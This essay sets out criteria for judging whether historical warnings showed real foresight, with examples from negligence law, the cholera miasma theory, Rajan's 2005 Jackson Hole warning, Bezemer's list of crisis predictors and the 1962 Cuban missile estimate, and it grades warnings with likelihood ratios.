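In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered an accident that was predictable in outline but not in detail. One evening in November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp inside to explore. The lamp later fell into the hole and broke, some of the paraffin vaporised, and the flame set off an explosion. The younger boy fell in and was severely burned.

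The Scottish courts had rejected his claim because experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. The Lords allowed his appeal. Lord Guest broke the accident into steps: children might play with the lamp, it might tip over and break, and the spilled paraffin might catch fire. The lower courts had accepted that each step was foreseeable. The only surprise was that vapour had ignited rather than liquid, and Lord Guest thought that either way it was a burning accident. Lord Reid added that the defendant was liable even if the burns were much worse than anyone would have expected.

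Under these cases, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but usually not its extent or the exact way it happens.

Nine months later, however, the Court of Appeal ruled against an injured worker in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). A factory was heating metal parts in a bath of molten cyanide at 800°C, and somebody accidentally knocked the bath's asbestos-cement cover into the liquid. Nobody thought this was dangerous, and two men went closer to see where the cover had gone. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned the worker, who had come to deliver a message. Later experiments showed that above 500°C the cement gave off water, which turned to steam and threw the liquid out.

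The worker's lawyer argued that people knew a falling cover could splash someone, and that the eruption was only a more dramatic way for the same liquid to escape and burn him. Lord Pearce had also sat in the Edinburgh case, where he called the explosion "a variant of the foreseeable". This time he said it would be "quite unrealistic" to call the eruption a variant of splashing, and the worker lost his £150 in damages.

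In *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (2000), a council had left an abandoned boat beside a block of flats for more than two years. The boat looked sound but was rotten. The Law Gazette's *Tort* describes how two boys, aged 14 and 13, propped it up with a car jack and wood to repair it. The boat fell on the older boy and left him paraplegic.

The council did not dispute that it had been negligent, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment on the legal database BAILII. The question was whether it should have foreseen this accident. The trial judge described the risk broadly, as children meddling with the boat and being physically injured. *Regina v London Borough of Sutton, ex parte Jolley* explains that the Court of Appeal described the accident more narrowly, as an injury from working under a propped-up boat, and found for the council. The House of Lords restored the trial judge's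 decision and his award, which Litigation Letter's *Children's Mischief is Foreseeable* puts at £621,710.

### The risk standard in American law

Section 29 of the American Restatement (Third) of Torts limits liability to harms resulting from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", or legally wrongful (quoted in Reynolds and Scales, 2010, *New Duty and Causation Analysis*). A court first asks which dangers made the conduct careless, then whether the harm came from one of them.

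In the Restatement's example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, not because she might drop it. An unloaded gun of the same weight could have broken her toe just as easily. The hunter is therefore not liable for the broken toe, even though it would not have happened if he had kept the gun.

This standard excludes harms connected to the carelessness only by chance. In a 2014 passage reproduced in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, the US Supreme Court called a result "mere fortuity" when its link to the conduct is too weak. A warning can fail in a similar way. If the child's mother had objected that the gun might go off, the broken toe would not have shown that she was right.

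### How generally to describe the harm

The weakness of all these tests is that the answer depends on how broadly one describes the harm. In each of the last three English and Scottish cases, the accident was foreseeable only under a broad description.

| Case | Broad description | Narrow description | Description the final court preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hughes* | A lamp burns a child | Exploding paraffin vapour burns a child | Broad |
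| *Doughty* | Liquid escaping from the bath burns a worker | Liquid thrown out by a chemical reaction burns a worker | Narrow |
| *Jolley* | A child is hurt while meddling with a boat | A boat falls on a child who has propped it up to repair it | Broad |

Zipursky writes that foreseeability has an "accordion-like meaning", and lawyers on each side have an interest in stretching or squeezing it. The Restatement's standard is easier to apply in the shotgun case than in the boat case. Steenson (2023) explains that its key question is whether the harm was of the same "general type" as the harms that made the conduct wrongful, but people can disagree about how general the type should be. Precedents do not settle this either. Building Law Monthly's *OCCUPIER LIABLE TO CHILD FOR INJURIES SUSTAINED* takes *Jolley* to mean that judges should look at the facts of each case and not give too much weight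 to similar cases.

The decision in *Doughty* still rested on a factual distinction. Lord Justice Diplock pointed out that the cover created two separate risks. One, which everyone knew about, was that it would drop hard enough to splash people within about a foot of the bath. The other, then unknown, was that the heat would break it down and cause an eruption. The eruption injured the worker, who had not been splashed.

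Two risks are more likely to be separate if a precaution against one would not have prevented the other. Posting a watchman in Edinburgh would have prevented an ordinary fire as well as the explosion, and towing the boat away would have prevented every accident involving it. Lowering the cover gently into the bath would have prevented a splash but not an eruption. The test is not conclusive, however, because bolting the cover in place would have prevented both.

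### Notice and earlier incidents

What a defendant should have foreseen depends partly on what people had told it and what had happened before. Lawyers call this knowledge "notice". A defendant has actual notice of what it knew, and constructive notice of what it would have learned by taking reasonable care.

Earlier incidents are common evidence of notice. In *Wagon Mound No. 2*, the ship's engineer probably ought to have known that this kind of oil had caught fire on water before. The Privy Council contrasted this with *Bolton v Stone*, in which a cricket ball hit a woman on a quiet road. Balls had reached the road about six times in 28 years, so another was plainly foreseeable. But the chance of one hitting anybody was so small that the House of Lords thought it reasonable to take no precautions. Earlier incidents therefore help show how likely a harm was, as well as whether someone could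 have thought of it.

A lack of earlier incidents can be evidence too, and its strength depends on how long people had been watching. The Edinburgh workmen said that children had never bothered them, but Lord Guest was unimpressed because they had been at the site for only the five days before the accident. Even if children had come on one day in five, the chance of seeing none in five days would have been 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The cyanide bath's manufacturers had a much longer record to rely on, since factories in Britain and the United States had used the same kind of cover for more than 20 years.

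The earlier incident also has to be similar to the accident, which again depends on how the danger is described. A splash from the bath would have been a similar incident if the danger is described as escaping liquid, but not if it is described as the chemistry of the cover.

Whether a complaint gives notice depends on what the recipient could learn from it. Residents of the flats complained to the council about the abandoned boat. Even if they had complained only that it was an eyesore, the council would have learned that there was a boat to inspect, and an inspection could have revealed the rot. The complaint could therefore help to show that the council was at fault, even if the residents had not foreseen any injury.

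### Fraud by hindsight

Courts also try not to treat later knowledge as if the defendant had it at the time. In *Denny v. Barber* (1978), a shareholder accused Chase Manhattan, an American bank, of hiding the risks of its lending. Judge Henry Friendly called the claim "fraud by hindsight" because the shareholder had mostly taken what the bank disclosed in later annual reports and argued that it should have been in earlier ones.

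A loss does not show that an earlier optimistic statement was dishonest. An investor who alleges fraud has to point to other evidence, such as an internal memo from the same month that contradicted the company's public statements. Courts can dismiss a complaint that lacks such evidence before it reaches a jury. That seems wise, because telling jurors in the drawbridge experiment to avoid hindsight bias made little difference.

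Historians can borrow this requirement. A company's admission in March that a project had failed is poor evidence that it should have expected failure the previous June. A warning received that June is much better evidence, but the historian still has to ask whether the project failed for the reasons in the warning.

### Why a historian needs a stricter test

A court in a negligence case decides who should bear the cost of an accident. If the defendant carelessly created a danger that hurt the claimant, it would be unfair to excuse the defendant because the danger took an unusual form. Lord Pearce made this argument in *Hughes*, saying that accidents can happen in innumerable ways. The court does not have to ask whether anyone predicted the accident or had good reasons for predicting it.

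A historian who credits a warner makes a claim about the warner's reasoning, and so has to ask whether the reasons given matched the cause of the harm. Suppose two neighbours had written to the Post Office a few days before the Edinburgh accident. One warned that boys would take a lamp into the tent, drop it and set the paraffin alight. The other warned that the lamps would burn children because red light blisters the skin.

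Both neighbours predicted the kind of harm that occurred, a child being burned by a lamp. If the historian applied the court's test, the second neighbour would seem as perceptive as the first. But the second neighbour would have worried just as much about red electric lamps, which contain no paraffin, and would have been content with white paraffin lamps, which were just as dangerous.

The historian should not demand complete accuracy either, because then almost nobody would deserve credit. The first neighbour's explanation was correct except that it did not predict the explosion, and the comparison needs to allow for that small gap.

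### Comparing the routes link by link

Measuring mechanistic specificity already produces a list of the causal links in a warning. To judge how well the warning matches the actual route to harm, the historian lists the links in that route, using the best investigation available, and compares the two lists. The decision and the final harm do not count as links, because nobody would be discussing the warning if they had not occurred.

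Each link in the warning then gets full credit if it happened as described. It gets partial credit if something different happened at that point in the chain, but breaking the described link would still have prevented the harm. Otherwise it gets none. The table applies these rules to the first neighbour's letter and to an invented warning from a safety officer at the cyanide factory.

| Stated link | What happened | Credit |
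|---|---|---|
| **Neighbour:** boys take a lamp into the tent | They did | Full |
| **Neighbour:** the lamp falls and breaks | It fell into the manhole and broke | Full |
| **Neighbour:** the flame lights the spilled paraffin | The flame lit paraffin vapour, which exploded | Partial |
| **Safety officer:** the cover falls into the bath | It slid in | Full |
| **Safety officer:** the cover pushes liquid over the side | It sank, and steam threw the liquid out later | None |
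| **Safety officer:** the splash hits someone standing within a foot | The eruption hit people further away | None |

The point where the stated route departs from the actual one is more informative than the total of the credits, which a reader can raise or lower by dividing the route into more or fewer links. Lord Pearce reasoned this way about the boys in Edinburgh when he said that "the greater part of the path to injury" came before the explosion. The safety officer's route departs from the actual one as soon as the cover is in the liquid, so the explanation fails where it was supposed to show why the cover was dangerous.

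Some links also deserve more weight than others. Anybody could have guessed that a loose cover might fall in, but someone who had written that the cement would release water at high temperatures would have deserved a great deal of credit, even if they were wrong about how far the liquid would fly.

Sometimes nobody knows the actual route for certain. In *Hughes*, experts thought the vapour explanation improbable, and the court accepted it only because there was no other feasible one. The Privy Council also admitted that it was not certain how the oil in Sydney had caught fire. When several explanations are still plausible, the historian should compare the warning with each of them and report how much the grade changes. It also helps if the investigators had not read the warning, since they might otherwise adopt its explanation.

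### Letting the warning fix the level of description

The comparison still depends on how generally the historian describes each link. The fairest solution is to use the warning's own description. A link matches if a reasonable reader who saw its wording before the event would have taken it to cover what happened. This rule prevents admirers from broadening the wording afterwards and critics from narrowing it with details the warner never claimed.

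Suppose three residents had written to the council about the boat:

- The first wrote, "A child will get hurt on that boat." This covers the accident in *Jolley*, so it matches, but it names no causal link and scores almost nothing for mechanistic specificity.
- The second wrote that a child would fall through the rotten deck. According to *Jolley v Sutton [2000] 1 WLR 1082*, the boat fell because the jack went through rotten wood. The second resident was wrong about the fall but right about the rot, and replacing the rotten wood would probably have prevented the accident. This deserves partial credit.
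- The third wrote that a child would cut a hand on the propeller. The propeller had nothing to do with the accident, so this warning gets no credit, even though it correctly predicted that a child would be hurt.

The rule does not penalize precision, even though the first resident's warning matched the harm and the third's did not. The first warning matched because it was vague, so it does poorly on specificity. The second resident's letter is better evidence of foresight than the first's, although it matches only partly.

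A warner can also be precise without claiming that only one thing could go wrong. Someone who writes "The wood is rotten and could give way, for example under a child standing on the deck" is making a general claim about the wood, with the deck as an example, so a jack going through the wood would fully match the warning. If the wording is unclear, the warner's proposed remedy is often a good guide to what they meant. Someone who asked the council to remove the boat was probably worried about more than the propeller, but someone who asked for a propeller guard probably was not.

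As when grading mechanistic specificity, the historian should choose the level of description before studying how the harm came about, or at least quote the words that determined that choice.

### Miasma and cholera

Nineteenth-century reformers' warnings about filth and cholera are a difficult test, because the reformers were right about the danger and much of the remedy but wrong about the cause. Cholera first reached Britain in 1831, and many doctors believed it came from miasma, poisonous air given off by rotting matter. In his 1842 report on the sanitary condition of the labouring population, Edwin Chadwick blamed much disease on air made impure by decomposing animal and vegetable matter, as well as on damp and overcrowding. He called for drains, refuse removal and better water supplies. When cholera returned in 1848, he and his colleagues on the new General Board of Health applied the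 same reasoning to it.

A bacterium causes cholera. Infected people pass it in their faeces, and others swallow it, usually in contaminated water or food.

| Stated route | Actual route | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Rotting filth of any kind builds up near homes | Sewage containing the bacterium builds up near homes and water supplies | Partial |
| The filth poisons the air | The sewage contaminates drinking water | None |
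| People breathe in the poison | People swallow the bacterium | None |

The miasma theorists warned that filth causes cholera through the air, and we should judge their warning at that level of detail. Their route differs from the actual one at the second link, because cholera spreads mainly through contaminated water. The warning would match very well if we described it only as "filth somehow causes cholera".

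The mistake had practical consequences. In 1848 and 1849, London's sewer commissioners, who included Chadwick, had sewage flushed from the drains into the Thames to get it away from people's homes. Several companies took the city's drinking water from the same river. Flushing made sense if the danger was in the air, but it probably helped spread the disease. More than 14,000 Londoners died in that epidemic.

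The physician John Snow argued in 1849 that people caught cholera by swallowing something from the evacuations of the sick. Five years later he found a way to test this against the miasma theory, which blamed bad air. In parts of south London, two water companies had laid pipes along the same streets. The Lambeth company had moved its intake upstream, above most of London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall company still drew water from the dirty part of the river, so neighbours breathed the same air but drank different water. In the first seven weeks of the 1854 epidemic, Snow counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall and 37 per 10,000 supplied by Lambeth. Someone who believed the miasma theory had no reason to expect such a difference.

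The miasma theorists had some evidence. William Farr, a government statistician, found that in the 1849 epidemic, London districts higher above the Thames had lower death rates, as one would expect if bad air collected on low ground. Low districts also tended to have dirtier water, but it took a comparison like Snow's to show that dirty water was the better explanation.

They were also not merely lucky, unlike the resident who believed in a seven-year flood cycle. Someone who expected cholera to be worst where sewage lay around would have predicted well in many towns, because sewage was part of the actual route too. The method was fairly reliable for predicting where cholera would strike but unreliable for working out how to stop it.

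The miasma warnings are therefore good evidence that some of the harm was foreseeable. A town that let sewage collect around its houses could not reasonably claim it had no reason to expect an epidemic. But the warnings do not show that anyone could have foreseen the danger of drinking water that looked and smelled clean. Snow's 1849 argument is some evidence that this danger was foreseeable, and his 1854 figures are much stronger evidence. The warnings also do not justify blaming the sewer commissioners for contaminating the river, because the commissioners were doing what the miasma theory recommended.

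The theory later led to a decision that worked. In the hot summer of 1858, the stench of the Thames got so bad that Parliament gave London the money and powers to build a new sewer system. The sewers removed much of the smell, but they protected people from cholera by carrying sewage away from the water supply. London's last major cholera epidemic was in 1866, mostly in eastern districts where the new system was not yet working and a company had supplied contaminated water.

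## Uptake, or what informed contemporaries made of the warning

Few doctors accepted John Snow's argument about cholera in 1849. Perhaps his evidence was still too thin, or perhaps they were too attached to the miasma theory to judge it fairly. Applying the fourth criterion, uptake, often requires telling such explanations apart. An informed contemporary is someone who knew enough about the subject at the time to assess the warner's reasons.

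Uptake has one advantage over the other criteria, because hindsight bias can't have affected a response recorded before the outcome.

### Five kinds of response

Suppose the director who opposed the merger writes to the board that the two companies' stock systems are incompatible, and the finance chief notes in her diary that the director is right. Private agreement like this is usually sincere, because the writer gains nothing from it. Her note shows that someone close to the decision found the argument convincing. Unless she told the board or its members had the same information, the note isn't evidence about what the board could have seen.

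A warehouse manager then backs the director at a staff meeting. Public agreement makes it harder for the board to dismiss the objection as one person's eccentricity, and it is more convincing if the manager risks losing a promotion by speaking up. But the manager may simply be afraid that the merger will close the warehouse.

The head of IT writes back that a contractor can convert the stock records within a month. A reasoned reply can be good evidence of foreseeability even when it rejects the warning, because it shows that the recipient understood how the harm might arise. The historian can also check the reply. If such conversions had always taken a year, the board had a poor reason for going ahead.

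Action is especially good evidence of foreseeability because it shows that the harm seemed likely enough to affect a decision. The works manager at Morts Dock, for example, stopped the welding because of the risk of fire. But people can act for several reasons. A warehouse manager who hires extra staff for December may be expecting lost orders or only a busy Christmas.

Silence is the hardest response to interpret. The board may not have read the letter, may have thought it too weak to answer, or may have had no answer. Staff may have agreed with the letter but been afraid to say so.

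### The argument from uptake

The argument that uptake shows foreseeability has three premises:

1. Before the outcome, informed people judged the warner's reasons to be good.
2. They did so because of the reasons themselves, and not because they shared the warner's commitments.
3. They had no evidence that the decision maker could not have obtained.

If all three are true, the reasons were available to the decision maker and were not peculiar to one person.

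If a famous economist gives a warning, colleagues may call it convincing out of deference, without having examined it. They are more likely to have judged the reasons if they restate the argument in their own words, add to it or dispute part of it.

Shared incentives can undermine the second premise. Consultants who sold Y2K repairs had a motive to agree with warnings about Y2K, whatever the evidence. A consultant's opinion is more credible when they stand to lose money by giving it, as when they tell clients that they don't need the repairs.

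Friends may agree out of loyalty, or because they have the same teachers and read the same things. In a small field, as AI safety was when OpenAI and MIRI drew their early objections, most of the people able to judge an objection may know its author. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of n people have a correlation of r with one another, their average opinion is only as reliable as that of this many independent people:

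n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 12 people and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is about 1.8.

Herding, in which people copy those who spoke before them, has a similar effect even among strangers. Suppose sound and unsound warnings are equally common, and each of 100 people who study a warning in private judges it correctly two times in three. They then announce their verdicts one at a time. If the first two call the warning sound, the third should agree even after privately reaching the opposite view, because two verdicts outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so all 100 end up agreeing. Their agreement reflects only the first two private judgements, and it will be wrong one time in five.

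The third premise fails if the people who agreed with the warning had seen evidence that the decision maker could not have seen. For example, an engineer might support a warning because of secret tests at a rival firm. If the test results were in the decision maker's own company files, the premise holds, since a careful manager could have asked for them.

Even when all three premises are true, they show only that a decision maker could reasonably have accepted the warning. If other informed people weighed the same reasons and rejected them, a careful person might have rejected them too.

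### Rajan at Jackson Hole

A warning about the financial system drew several of these responses in a single session. In August 2005, economists and central bankers met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to review the career of Alan Greenspan, who had led the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, for 18 years. Raghuram Rajan, research director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), presented a paper there. In his speech, *The Greenspan Era* (Rajan, 2005), he said his views were personal and meant to provoke discussion.

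In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) argued that professional investment managers had taken over much of the work of banks. Their pay encouraged them to take risks that brought good returns in most years and severe losses in rare ones. He thought the economy might, under some conditions, be more exposed to financial turmoil than before, and he proposed policies to weaken the managers' incentive to take excessive risk.

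Retellings now usually simplify how Rajan's warning was received. In The Week's *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger the world* (2026), the "elite crowd" brushes it aside. Some of those present did reject it firmly. According to the transcript in the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* (2005), Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise "slightly Luddite" and "largely misguided". He compared finance to transport, where people had grown complacent about safety and the worst accidents had become bigger, though few would want to go back to travelling under their own power. Summers thus conceded part of the argument to Rajan, who was also worried about rare but very large accidents.

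Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied in detail. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005), he summarised the argument fairly and then gave reasons for doubting it:

- Individual investors could take more risk without making the whole system more dangerous, because new financial products spread risk among people willing to bear it.
- Output and inflation had varied much less over the previous 20 years.
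- Between 2001 and 2003, share prices had fallen steeply and defaults had risen, yet lenders had not cut off credit.
- Most investment managers worked for institutions with long-term reputations to protect, which would restrain them.

Kohn's reply shows that a senior official at the Federal Reserve understood the mechanism in 2005. His reasons were respectable, but some were stronger than others. Twenty calm years are weak evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of a serious crisis starting is 2 per cent a year, the chance of none in 20 years is 0.98²⁰, or about two in three. The years 2001 to 2003 were a better test because something had gone wrong. But much of the loss then fell on shareholders, so the episode was weaker evidence of what would happen if banks themselves were short of money.

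Kohn also said that watching Greenspan had strongly influenced his view, and Summers said he too had learned from Greenspan. Their rejections of the warning were therefore not fully independent, and the occasion was a poor one for telling Greenspan that his approach had made the system fragile. This doesn't refute Kohn's factual claims, which anyone could check.

In *Commentary*, the economist Hyun Song Shin (2005) said that, unlike Kohn, he had "more sympathy" with Rajan's diagnosis. He argued in his own terms that people can sell easily only if others want to buy, so a market depends on its members wanting to do different things and can fail when they all want to do the same thing.

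Rajan had thanked both Shin and Kohn for comments on an earlier draft, and Kohn still disagreed with him, so the thanks give little reason to attribute Shin's agreement to friendship. Shin's response is good evidence that an informed person could see the weakness in the system from what economists knew in 2005. It is not evidence that anyone there could have foreseen when a crisis would come or that American mortgages would start it, because Shin was agreeing with a diagnosis rather than a forecast.

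### Bezemer's twelve

After the crisis of 2008, many officials said that nobody had predicted it. Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, searched for people who had, and counted them only if they met four conditions:

- They explained how they had reached their conclusion.
- They predicted a recession as well as a fall in property prices, and explained how one would lead to the other.
- They had made the prediction themselves, in public, so that it did not rest on somebody else's claim.
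- They gave some indication of the timing.

Twelve people passed, including Nouriel Roubini and Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale. Rajan did not, because he had given no timing. Requiring timing makes sense for judging a forecast, but a regulator who was deciding in 2005 whether to restrict managers' pay did not need to know the year of the crisis. The requirement was also easy to meet. Bezemer's list of forecasts by Kurt Richebächer, who wrote an investment newsletter, includes one from 2001 of a deep recession "in the foreseeable future".

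Twelve people who reach similar conclusions separately can be as informative as twelve who accept one person's warning. Bezemer knew that some of his twelve might simply have repeated the same warning until it came true. But he argued that lucky guessers would share little theory, whereas these twelve were all concerned with debt and with how money flows between households, firms and banks.

A shared theory is evidence against random guessing, but it also makes the twelve less independent. People who all believe that rising debt ends in disaster will all predict disaster every time debt rises, and will all be right when one comes. Bezemer couldn't rule this out because he searched only for successes. He would have had to find everyone who reasoned this way and count the crises they predicted that never happened.

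The theory was more prominent in some of the twelve cases than in others. Wynne Godley used a detailed accounting model of the American economy. Fred Harrison, a British commentator, relied on an 18-year cycle in property prices inferred from two centuries of records. His cycle has better support than the resident's seven-year flood cycle, but two centuries contain only about 11 property cycles.

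Some of the twelve also had close connections. Jakob Madsen, a Danish economist, supervised the thesis that put his student Jens Sørensen on the list. Bezemer thanks Sørensen for help with the Danish data, and another of the twelve, Michael Hudson, for conversations about the paper. Their help makes Bezemer a less detached judge of the predictions, but it does not undermine the predictions themselves. He also quotes Paul Volcker, a former head of the Federal Reserve, as saying that the challenge for central bankers was to prove Richebächer wrong. This is high praise from someone well informed, but Volcker was a long-standing friend of Richebächer.

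One apparent success has since become doubtful. Steve Keen, an economist in Sydney, wrote in 2006 that Australia might already be in recession. When Bezemer published his paper in June 2009, official forecasters expected the Australian economy to shrink that year, but Australia avoided a recession.

Most economists did not accept such warnings. Bezemer quotes a newspaper report from December 2006 that only "a handful" expected a recession led by housing. An IMF report that year found little evidence that likely falls in property prices would cause a system-wide financial crisis, so Rajan's speech does not seem to have persuaded even his own employer. Dean Baker, who ran a think tank in Washington and was one of the twelve, had sought a reasoned reply in 2004 by sponsoring a $1,000 prize for the most convincing argument that there was no housing bubble. A researcher for the Federal Reserve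 won it.

This weak uptake would be strong evidence against foreseeability if each economist and banker had judged the warnings independently. Luis Garicano, a professor at the London School of Economics, suggested that they had not. When Queen Elizabeth asked why nobody had noticed the danger, he replied, "At every stage, someone was relying on somebody else." If he was right, many people's confidence depended on the judgement of a few.

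Bezemer's list disproves the claim that nobody predicted the crisis. Shin's response to Rajan is better evidence that the crisis was partly foreseeable, because Shin was an informed contemporary who examined Rajan's reasons beforehand and found them good.

### The missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began sending large quantities of arms to Cuba. The Wilson Quarterly's *Cuban Missile Crisis* (1982) recounts that American U-2 spy planes found anti-aircraft missiles there but no solid evidence of missiles that could threaten the United States.

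John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected that such missiles were coming. He reasoned that the Soviets would not have built such an expensive air-defence system just to protect Cuba's own forces, and that they probably wanted to stop the U-2s from seeing something more important. He was in France for much of September and cabled his thoughts to headquarters. The CIA (1992) calls these messages the "honeymoon cables" in a volume of documents on the crisis.

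His analysts reached the opposite conclusion in an estimate that the heads of the intelligence agencies approved on 19 September. Sherman Kent, who led the office responsible for it, reproduces its conclusions in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). The analysts judged that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Cuba's communist government from an American attack. They thought medium-range missiles there would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, but that installing them would be inconsistent with Soviet practice and policy. On 14 October a U-2 photographed the missile sites.

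McCone proposed a mechanism and relied on evidence that the analysts also had. But his argument was not conclusive, because the air-defence sites made sense on either theory. The United States had backed an invasion of Cuba the year before, and a government expecting another would want air defences. His argument therefore depended on how much the Soviets would spend to protect an ally.

The analysts considered the possibility. *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, which reads as a message to him despite the State Department's title, reported that the draft estimate discussed medium-range missiles in detail. *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20*, apparently written by McCone despite its title, questioned the estimate's conclusion about Soviet risk-taking. It suggested that the Soviets might take an unexpected risk because a base in Cuba would be valuable to bargain with elsewhere.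 This was a good point, but it came a day after the agencies had approved the estimate.

Kent's defence rests largely on the evidence available by 19 September. The CIA's inspector general later examined more than a thousand reports from people in Cuba, dating from the six months to 14 October, and found eight that might have referred to offensive missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have made analysts stop and think, but those all arrived after the estimate. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly shown that reports from the ground were wrong. Kent believed that if analysts had revised the estimate in early October, they would only have softened "highly unlikely" and added a sentence or two about the new evidence.

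He also argued that his office had understood the situation better than the Soviets had. The analysts had expected the United States to react strongly to missiles in Cuba, and it did. He wrote that they missed the Soviet decision to send the missiles because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

This is the weakest part of Kent's case, because anyone forecasting what a leader will do has to allow for the leader's mistakes. Kent suggested that the Soviets might have thought American resolve was weakening after setbacks in Cuba, Berlin and Laos. Those setbacks had happened well before September 1962, so the analysts could have considered the same explanation then.

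Kent was sure that the estimators had weighed the evidence with open minds. Smith (2007) replies in *The Perils of Analysis* that knowing about mental traps isn't enough to avoid them. Another CIA publication, *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, calls the estimate one of the agencies' "greatest estimative blunders". The outcome may have influenced that verdict, since the same estimate would have looked sensible if Khrushchev had decided not to send the missiles.

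### When weak uptake counts against a warning

Strong uptake is better evidence that a harm was foreseeable than weak uptake is that it was not, because independent experts seldom accept a bad argument but may fail to accept a good one for many reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that they publicly accept a warning in 40 per cent of cases where the harm was foreseeable and 5 per cent of cases where it was not. Starting from even odds, acceptance raises the probability that the harm was foreseeable to 89 per cent, while non-acceptance lowers it only to 39 per cent.

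If experts would lose their jobs for agreeing with a warning, and therefore speak up a tenth as often as they otherwise would, their failure to endorse it lowers the probability that it showed foreseeability from 50 per cent to 49. If they never received the warning, their silence doesn't change the probability. Weak uptake is therefore substantial evidence against foreseeability only when the warning reached people who were free to endorse it.

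A historian has to check whether a warning reached informed contemporaries and how they judged it. In December 2008 Glenn Stevens, the governor of Australia's central bank, said he did not know anyone who had predicted the events of the previous year and a half. The economist Steve Keen had been warning of a financial crisis on Australian radio since 2005. Either the warnings had not reached Stevens or he did not count them as predictions. His response would be evidence of their quality only in the second case.

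McCone's suspicion reached people who could judge it. They worked for him, so they had more career incentive to agree than to disagree, and Kent describes a procedure meant to record dissent when the agencies could not reach a common view. But they were less independent of one another than one might expect of so large a group. Kent estimates that a thousand or more people might contribute to a major estimate, yet he admits that senior staff saw only the reports that earlier readers had passed on, and that an early reader who disbelieved a true report could discredit it. They may also have felt some political pressure, since the White House had said on 4 September that the missiles in Cuba were defensive, and Republicans were attacking it over Cuba before the congressional elections.

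The analysts' rejection is therefore moderate evidence that nobody could have confidently predicted the missiles by 19 September. It is much weaker evidence that the risk was too small to affect any decision. Both McCone and his analysts had taken the possibility seriously enough to write it down. It was hardly a reason to invade Cuba, but it was a good reason to photograph the island more often, despite the added danger from the new air-defence missiles.

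## Combining the criteria into a grade

McCone's suspicion about Cuba relied on a plausible mechanism and proved correct, but the analysts who knew most about the subject rejected it. The four criteria often conflict in this way. Counting how many criteria a warning meets would give a trivial success the same weight as a striking one. A likelihood ratio avoids this by measuring every finding on the same scale.

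### The likelihood ratio

Suppose police find a burglar's footprint, and a suspect's shoes have the same sole. If the suspect left the print, a match was almost certain. If somebody else did, and 2 per cent of people wear that sole, the chance of a match was 2 per cent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.02, or 50, meaning that a match is 50 times as probable if the suspect left the print as if somebody else did.

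In a town of 10,000 people, with no other evidence, the odds that the suspect is guilty start at 1 to 9,999. The shoe match multiplies those odds by 50, to about 1 to 200, because roughly 200 other people in the town wear the same shoes. The match therefore does not make the suspect 50 times as likely to be guilty as innocent.

For a warning, the ratio is

P(a warning like this, if the outcome was foreseeable) / P(a warning like this, if the warner was guessing)

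where "like this" covers everything the historian found under the four criteria. A ratio of 1 means that the warning is no evidence either way. For the writer who named which of a machine's 20 parts would fail, and how, it was 40. It can also fall below 1, since Denrell and Fang found that bold predictions that come true can be a sign of bad judgement.

The ratio is a grade for the warning alone. Two historians can agree that it is 5 and still disagree about whether the harm was foreseeable, because only one had already seen flood records that made it look foreseeable. For the same reason, a low ratio doesn't show that the harm was unforeseeable.

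### Forty objections and one success

Historians usually notice a warning because it came true, and if enough people object to a decision, one of them will probably be right by luck. Suppose 40 people object for unrelated reasons, and each objection has a 5 per cent chance of coming true by luck. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87

Now suppose that the harm could come about by five equally likely routes, and that an objection counts only if it also names the right one. Each guess then has a 1 per cent chance of success, and the chance of at least one success is

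1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33

A historian who searched all 40 objections for a success has to use these figures, 0.87 and 0.33, as the denominators of the ratios. Suppose that if the harm was foreseeable, there was a 95 per cent chance that someone would predict it and an 80 per cent chance that someone would also name the route. Finding someone who predicted the harm then has a ratio of 0.95/0.87, or 1.1, which is almost worthless as evidence. Finding someone who also named the route has a ratio of 0.8/0.33, or 2.4.

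The result is very different if the historian chose the objector without knowing who had been right, for example by deciding to read only the chief engineer's memo. One person guessing has a 1 per cent chance of naming both the harm and the route. If the engineer had a 30 per cent chance of doing so when the harm was foreseeable, the ratio is 30.

### When objections are not independent

People often repeat one another's objections. If the 40 objections consist of eight arguments, each made by five people, there are only eight chances to be lucky. The chance of at least one success falls from 87 per cent to 34 per cent, or from 33 per cent to 8 per cent if the route must also match. But one lucky argument makes five people look right, and a historian could easily mistake them for independent witnesses, so it is safer to count the arguments than the people who made them.

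Objections can also contradict one another, which makes a lucky success more likely. One critic may say a company is hiring too fast while another says it is hiring too slowly. If 20 critics predict 20 different outcomes, one of which must happen, one critic will be right.

A single critic's predictions may also depend on one another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes someone in 2023 who thinks either candidate is equally likely to win the next American presidential election. This person could pick a winner and base every forecast about 2025 politics on that choice. Half the time, dozens of forecasts would look excellent because of one lucky guess. Likewise, a critic who correctly predicted ten consequences of a decision may have been right about only one thing, on which all ten predictions depended.

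### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

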